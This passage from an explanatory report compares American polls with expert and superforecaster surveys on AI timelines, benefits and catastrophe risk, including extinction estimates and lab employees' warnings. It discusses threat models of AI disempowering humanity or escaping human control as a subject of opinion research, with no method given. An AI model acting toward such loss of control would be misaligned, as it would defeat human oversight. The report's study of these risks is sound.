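Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, as in the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described, according to the fuller analysis from the Future of Life Institute (2025). People can therefore want limits on superintelligence without accepting the argument that makes many campaigners think those limits are urgent.

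### Who was behind the polls

Some organisations that measure opinion on AI also campaign about it, and they choose both the questions and the headlines.

| Poll | Sample | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Public First, for the news outlet |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | American adults | The university, with its computing and business schools |
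| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | The Associated Press and NORC |
| ABC News, October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | The magazine |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | The institute |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | The institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence |
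| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 adults | The University of Wisconsin–Madison, its alumni research foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute |

Not every organisation states who paid for its polls. AP-NORC (2025) names The Associated Press and NORC as the funders of its September 2025 poll, and they presumably funded the 2026 poll too.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found 73% support for strong regulation. That figure does not look inflated, since the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no obvious stake in the answer, found 86% support for independent standards. A sponsor's influence is easier to suspect in questions about stopping AI development. The institute found 64% support for an immediate pause, while Politico found 48% when its poll gave people a reason to continue. But the institute asked almost a year earlier, so events and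 sampling could also have contributed to the gap.

### Paying for AI safety research and trusting the people who do it

There is very little evidence on public views of AI safety research. The closest figures on funding come from Eom and colleagues, who asked about "research that involves artificial intelligence" in general. Of their respondents, 61% supported such research, 52% supported industry funding for it, and 47% supported federal funding, while 32% opposed federal funding.

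These answers don't measure support for safety research, because "AI research" includes using AI to find drugs, building more powerful models and finding ways to keep those models under control. Someone who fears superintelligence could oppose building more powerful models but gladly fund research on controlling them. When asked which principles should guide AI research, people favoured safety, transparency and accountability. Safety research might therefore have more support than AI research as a whole, but this is a guess based on a related question.

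General confidence in science could affect support for AI research as much as any view of AI does. Eom and colleagues measured how much people trust science and defer to scientists. Among those who scored high, 62% supported federal funding of AI research, compared with 32% of those who scored low. If the same divide applies to AI safety research, its advocates may find it hardest to persuade people who distrust scientists, however dangerous those people think AI is.

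A proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey comes closer to measuring support for spending on safety research. It would authorise a federal office for testing AI, and two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported it. Testing is part of safety research, but authorising an office is not the same as funding it, and the result doesn't cover research outside government. It would be better to ask people whether the government should spend more on keeping AI under human control if that left less money for something else they value.

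Trust depends on which experts people have in mind. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey asked whom people would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The institute reports that 69% gave answers that included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, and international bodies. Far fewer people chose companies or their leaders. The 69% figure doesn't measure trust in safety researchers, because "AI researchers" includes people who build AI as well as people who study its dangers.

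Other polls also find low trust in companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Gallup (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose leaders people distrust. The public might see these researchers as independent scientists or as company employees, and a pollster could probably get either result by mentioning or omitting the employer.

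Despite public distrust of company leaders, about half of Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Only 26% agreed with Emily Bender's view that such warnings are meant to make the products look powerful. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying" the warnings, but people who think Sam Altman is sincere may still think he is wrong.

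Many people who want the government to control AI apparently distrust the politicians who would have to write the rules. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

### Do worried people want more rules because they are worried?

Groups that worry more about AI often want more restrictions. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Harris voters were also more likely to want a pause (58% compared with 44%). Fear may have produced the demand for a pause, but these differences don't establish that it did.

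Party loyalty could explain both differences. Trump dismisses the danger and opposes a slowdown, so his supporters may have taken both opinions from him, and his opponents may have reacted against both. Support for regulation could also cause worry, if people who already favour it pay more attention to warnings. Or distrust of technology companies could lead people both to expect harm and to want someone to supervise the companies. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The message experiments could, and in them fearful texts changed views on policy only a little.

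Democrats and Republicans have probably moved apart only recently on how dangerous they think AI is. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between them in how risky they thought AI was for society. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that since 2023, concern about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.

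Support for controlling AI has not split by party the way worry has. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the parties were five points apart on the off switch and one point apart on whether companies should demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans. If worry were the main reason people wanted rules, the growing gap in worry should have produced a gap in support for them. Some Republicans may want control for national security reasons or because they dislike the companies.

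Age differences are another reason not to read too much into a correlation between fear of AI and support for regulation, because surveys disagree about which age groups worry most. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35, and younger voters were also less supportive of mandatory review of new models. But in the October poll for ABC News, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65%, and Eom and colleagues also found that the youngest adults were the most likely to see high risks. Either the institute's opt-in panel attracted unusually optimistic young voters, or young people are excited about AI and also think it is bad for society.

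### A danger that few people put first

Asking people to name their top issues is a harder test of concern than asking them about AI directly. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction.

A quarter of the voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two priorities. About 2% expected extinction and did rank AI that highly. So roughly one in 14 of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on whether people treated AI as a political priority.

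The magazine's headline attributes this to voters not caring, but other explanations are at least as good. Voters may think that no politician can do anything about extinction, or that it is decades away and this month's rent is more urgent. Some may have answered "likely" without having thought about the question before. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. His evidence is that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI.

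The form of the question matters here too. Gallup (2026) asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The word "today" discourages people from naming a future danger, however large. The polling firm Echelon Insights asks voters to pick the biggest issue from 16 options (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). Its question also ends with "today", but the list may prompt answers people would not have volunteered.

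Despite the alarm in September, voters ranked other issues above AI ahead of the November midterm elections. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were their top priorities in late October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) likewise reports that an AP-NORC survey put living costs well ahead of AI. This fits the Seismic Foundation's 2025 results from five countries, including Britain.

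Large majorities support regulating AI, but it is a low priority for most voters, so few will punish legislators for doing nothing. This gives more influence to groups that care intensely, such as AI companies and campaigners for a ban. Data centres are the most likely exception, because voters can see them and candidates can promise to stop them. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% opposed having one in their community, and Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres played a prominent part in major races.

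How much voters care about an issue can also change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls before 2022 did not show how strongly voters would react when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In June, three-quarters of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the magazine's poll with Jain, worries that this will take a crisis.

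## How public expectations compare with expert assessments of risk

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and members of the public the same questions. The public expected slower progress in AI, smaller benefits and a lower chance of a major disaster than the experts did. The last result is surprising because the public can look far more frightened than the experts in polls that offer answers such as "likely" and "unlikely". Timing, benefit and catastrophe need separate comparisons, since a person who is close to the experts on one can be far from them on another.

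### Who counts as an expert

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what people meant by "expert" (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Anyone who surveys AI experts also has to ask what the word means.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. These researchers know how the systems work, but few study wars, governments or the spread of technology. Employees of AI companies have seen models that outsiders have not, but their income may depend on those models.

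In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, announced a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. For a separate study of the economy, it recruited 69 leading economists and 52 AI specialists, according to beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. A superforecaster may know less about AI than a chatbot's designer but more about how often confident predictions fail. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the panel, says there had been little systematic work on expert and public views together. The table shows some of the three groups' answers from April to June 2026.

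| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| How large will AI's impact be by 2040? (electricity = 8) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Will AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years be positive? (share saying yes) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Will AI make people worse at forming meaningful relationships? (share saying yes) | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
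| How likely is a major AI-driven harm event by 2050? | 62% | 70% | 35% |

### When powerful AI will come

In 2023 Americans seemed to expect powerful AI within a few years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 adults between May and July 2023 how far off several kinds of AI were. Among those who did not answer "never", the median was two years for AGI (about 2025) and five years for superintelligence (about 2028).

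These dates are only a rough guide to what the public expects. The median was five years for "human-level AI" and two for AGI, although many people use the two terms for the same thing. The researchers defined robots and language models for participants but not AGI, so some people were probably guessing what it meant. Leaving out everyone who answered "never" also makes the median earlier than it would be for the whole sample.

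Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for AGI, but for a much more demanding kind. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

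The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. It applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%

This is approximate because the two numbers are medians of separate answers. Comparing the public's figure of two years with the experts' figure of 2050 would not be meaningful, because the two groups answered different questions three years apart.

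The question about eight-hour tasks makes a fairer comparison. It uses a measure from the research group METR, which times human experts on a software task and then tests whether a model can do it. The median expert gave even odds that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. When asked about a specific ability instead of an undefined label, the public expected slower progress than the experts did.

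The public also expects AI to matter less than experts do. The panel used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10. Experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach Level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. Level 10 is probably the closest the panel's questions came to a god-like power, and most of its experts consider that outcome possible but unlikely.

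The public's average on this scale was lower than the experts', so a description that made AI sound more momentous could bring public opinion closer to expert opinion. It could also push people well past expert opinion, since anyone who believes that a god is coming would answer higher than 8.06.

### How good the forecasts have been

The experts' dates deserve less weight because experts underestimated recent progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for the panel, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

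The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

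Todd also underestimated progress on the FrontierMath test. In August 2025 he predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He attributes part of his error to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a steady trend it can be as significant as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results and describes the median forecast as "pretty good" for the most part. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, were 20 percentage points too low. The survey's participants and the institute's panel evidently had very different expectations of the same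 benchmark, so the forecasters' record depends on whose predictions are scored.

Todd's results are mainly about benchmarks and company revenue. He agrees that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. Experts' mistakes about mathematics also don't show that they have underestimated the danger. Faster progress could bring dangerous systems sooner, but it could also bring better tools for controlling them.

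Superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average on Silver's scale rose by 0.39, about twice as much as the experts' average, while the public's barely moved. They now forecast an earlier date for eight-hour tasks than the experts do, and are no longer the most sceptical group about AI's speed.

### How much good it will do

Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. The experts were people in the United States who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

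The institute asked its panel nearly the same question a year later. The experts' answer was almost identical, at 57.5%, but the public's was 42.0%, so the gap fell from 39 percentage points to about 16. This is more likely to reflect a difference between the institute's public panel and Pew's sample than a large rise in public optimism, because other polls show the public's mood getting worse. The institute's public panel answers detailed questions about AI, which may attract people interested in the subject or lead members to think about its uses.

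Experts and the public disagree particularly about whether AI will improve human judgement. Of the panel's experts, 58.3% expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, compared with only 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public thought people would get worse. The public's view is closer than the experts' to Uyar's prediction that people who rely on a superintelligence would lose the skill of deciding for themselves.

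About two-thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Superforecasters were more optimistic. The experts' hopes for AI are therefore selective, and citing them as evidence that AI will improve life in general would mean leaving out this result.

Experts' views also differ depending on where they work. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 25% of AI researchers in industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academic researchers agreed with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get permission first. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable tended to favour fast development and see more benefits than risks. They may expect AGI because they like the idea of it, or work on AI because they expect it to go well.

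Elected officials' expectations also matter, because officials write the rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local politicians in spring 2022 and another 500 in spring 2023. The share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Across both surveys, 52% said they felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, so expertise is unlikely to explain their pessimism. These figures are more than three years old.

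### How likely a catastrophe is

The most quoted estimate of the danger comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and her colleagues. They asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

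A small example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose eleven researchers give these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 80

The median is the sixth number, 5%. The numbers add up to 178, so the mean of all eleven is 16.2%. The two highest answers contribute 130 of the 178 points. Without them, the mean would be 5.3% and the median would still be 5%.

The median is the middle researcher's answer, so it would stay the same if the highest answer rose from 80% to 99%. The mean is better for someone who thinks each of the eleven is equally likely to be right, because it gives the two worried researchers as much weight as the two who answered zero. A campaigner can truthfully report that researchers see a 16% risk on average, and an opponent that the typical researcher sees 5%, but neither figure gives readers a good idea of how widely the answers varied.

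The survey also has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. About 14% of those invited answered, so many sceptics could have declined, although researchers who worry about extinction may also have had reasons not to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

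Without mentioning extinction, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the survey "suggests not". This need not contradict Grace's result. A researcher may put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about disinformation, just as many voters tell pollsters that extinction is likely but rank the cost of living above AI.

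In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to make forecasts and then try to persuade one another. After months of argument, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament took place before ChatGPT's release, so these numbers are mainly useful as evidence of how persistent the disagreement can be.

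The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. The institute collected these figures, its newest, between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
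|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the increase from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to governments and society having less time to adapt when progress is faster. Many arguments over whether experts are "worried" may therefore be about how fast AI progresses. AI that solves famous mathematical problems is already more than an assistant in at least one field.

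These percentages do not measure existential risk as campaigners use the term. The institute's question covers a disaster that kills a billion people, even if humanity recovers, but not a machine that takes permanent control without killing anyone. Someone who expects AI to become a tyrant could therefore still answer 0%. Grace's question does cover that case, through the word "disempowerment".

The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian by 2040. Experts who expected more such cases argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. On these figures, the experts consider human tyranny much more likely than AI killing a tenth of humanity, though the two forecasts have different end dates.

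### Why the public looks both more and less afraid

The institute's clearest comparison of public and expert views on danger concerns a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 35%, compared with 62% among experts. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires a machine with god-like power.

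Yet polls seem to show that about half of the public thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the AIMS survey two years earlier, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

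Taken at face value, these results are hard to reconcile with the institute's. Extinction would also be a disaster that killed at least 50 people, so nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than such a disaster. The samples differ, and the polls set no deadline of 2050. But people probably also say "somewhat likely" about things they merely cannot rule out, and think about how often such things happen when asked for a percentage. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely" and the other half to give a percentage.

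In the AIMS survey, 57.2% of respondents agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, and 47.9% thought extinction likely. These figures add up to about 105%, so at least 5% of respondents must have agreed with both. They could have meant that people will use AI they control to destroy one another, but it is more likely that some of them agreed with whatever they read.

Kestin and Soares adapted Grace's question for their Harvard audience. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%. But the audience was self-selected and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the gap does not show that the public is three times as worried as the experts.

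### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 several researchers at AI companies gave estimates far above the medians. They were responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and said that neither was acting responsibly. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three of them:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%.
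- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, without a date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates can't be meaningfully averaged. Williams's figure is conditional on governments and companies doing nothing, so his overall estimate could be much lower if he expects them to act. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave no number but said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

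The people who speak up after a colleague's resignation are unlikely to be typical of their companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, shows that concern was wider, though also milder. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could still sign the statement, because it asks for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate halt.

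On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These employees know things about unreleased models that neither Grace's researchers nor the public could have known. But "many" doesn't specify what share of employees held this view, and believing that a model is unsafe to release is much weaker than believing that it will end humanity.

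Opinion among researchers more generally may be moving in the same direction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the Quinnipiac poll in September, 77% of Americans chose one of those two options. Majorities of both groups favour restraint, though the public favours it more.

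### The expert median is not the right answer

The experts' median of 5% is the middle opinion among those who replied, and a different group of respondents could have produced a different median. With a disease or an earthquake, specialists have records of earlier cases, so it can be reasonable to treat their median as the true level of risk and to attribute the public's disagreement to ignorance. Nobody has a record of superintelligences, so disagreeing with the experts about them is not enough to show that the public is ignorant.

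Experts' estimates of the risk are extremely far apart. Yann LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. A member of the public with almost any estimate can find an expert who shares it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about the risks, the timelines and whether an intelligence explosion like the one Good described is possible.

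Knowing the probability that AI will cause human extinction would not settle the decision about regulation. Two people who both accept a figure of 5% can disagree over whether that risk is tolerable, and their views of AI's benefits will matter as much as any forecast. The roughly two-fifths of experts who do not expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions, or the majority who expect it to damage relationships, might reasonably demand restrictions even if they do not fear extinction.

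Experts can earn more trust through forecasts that have a deadline. No one could ever confirm a prediction of human extinction, but events over the next few years will settle several of the panel's forecasts. For example, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out.
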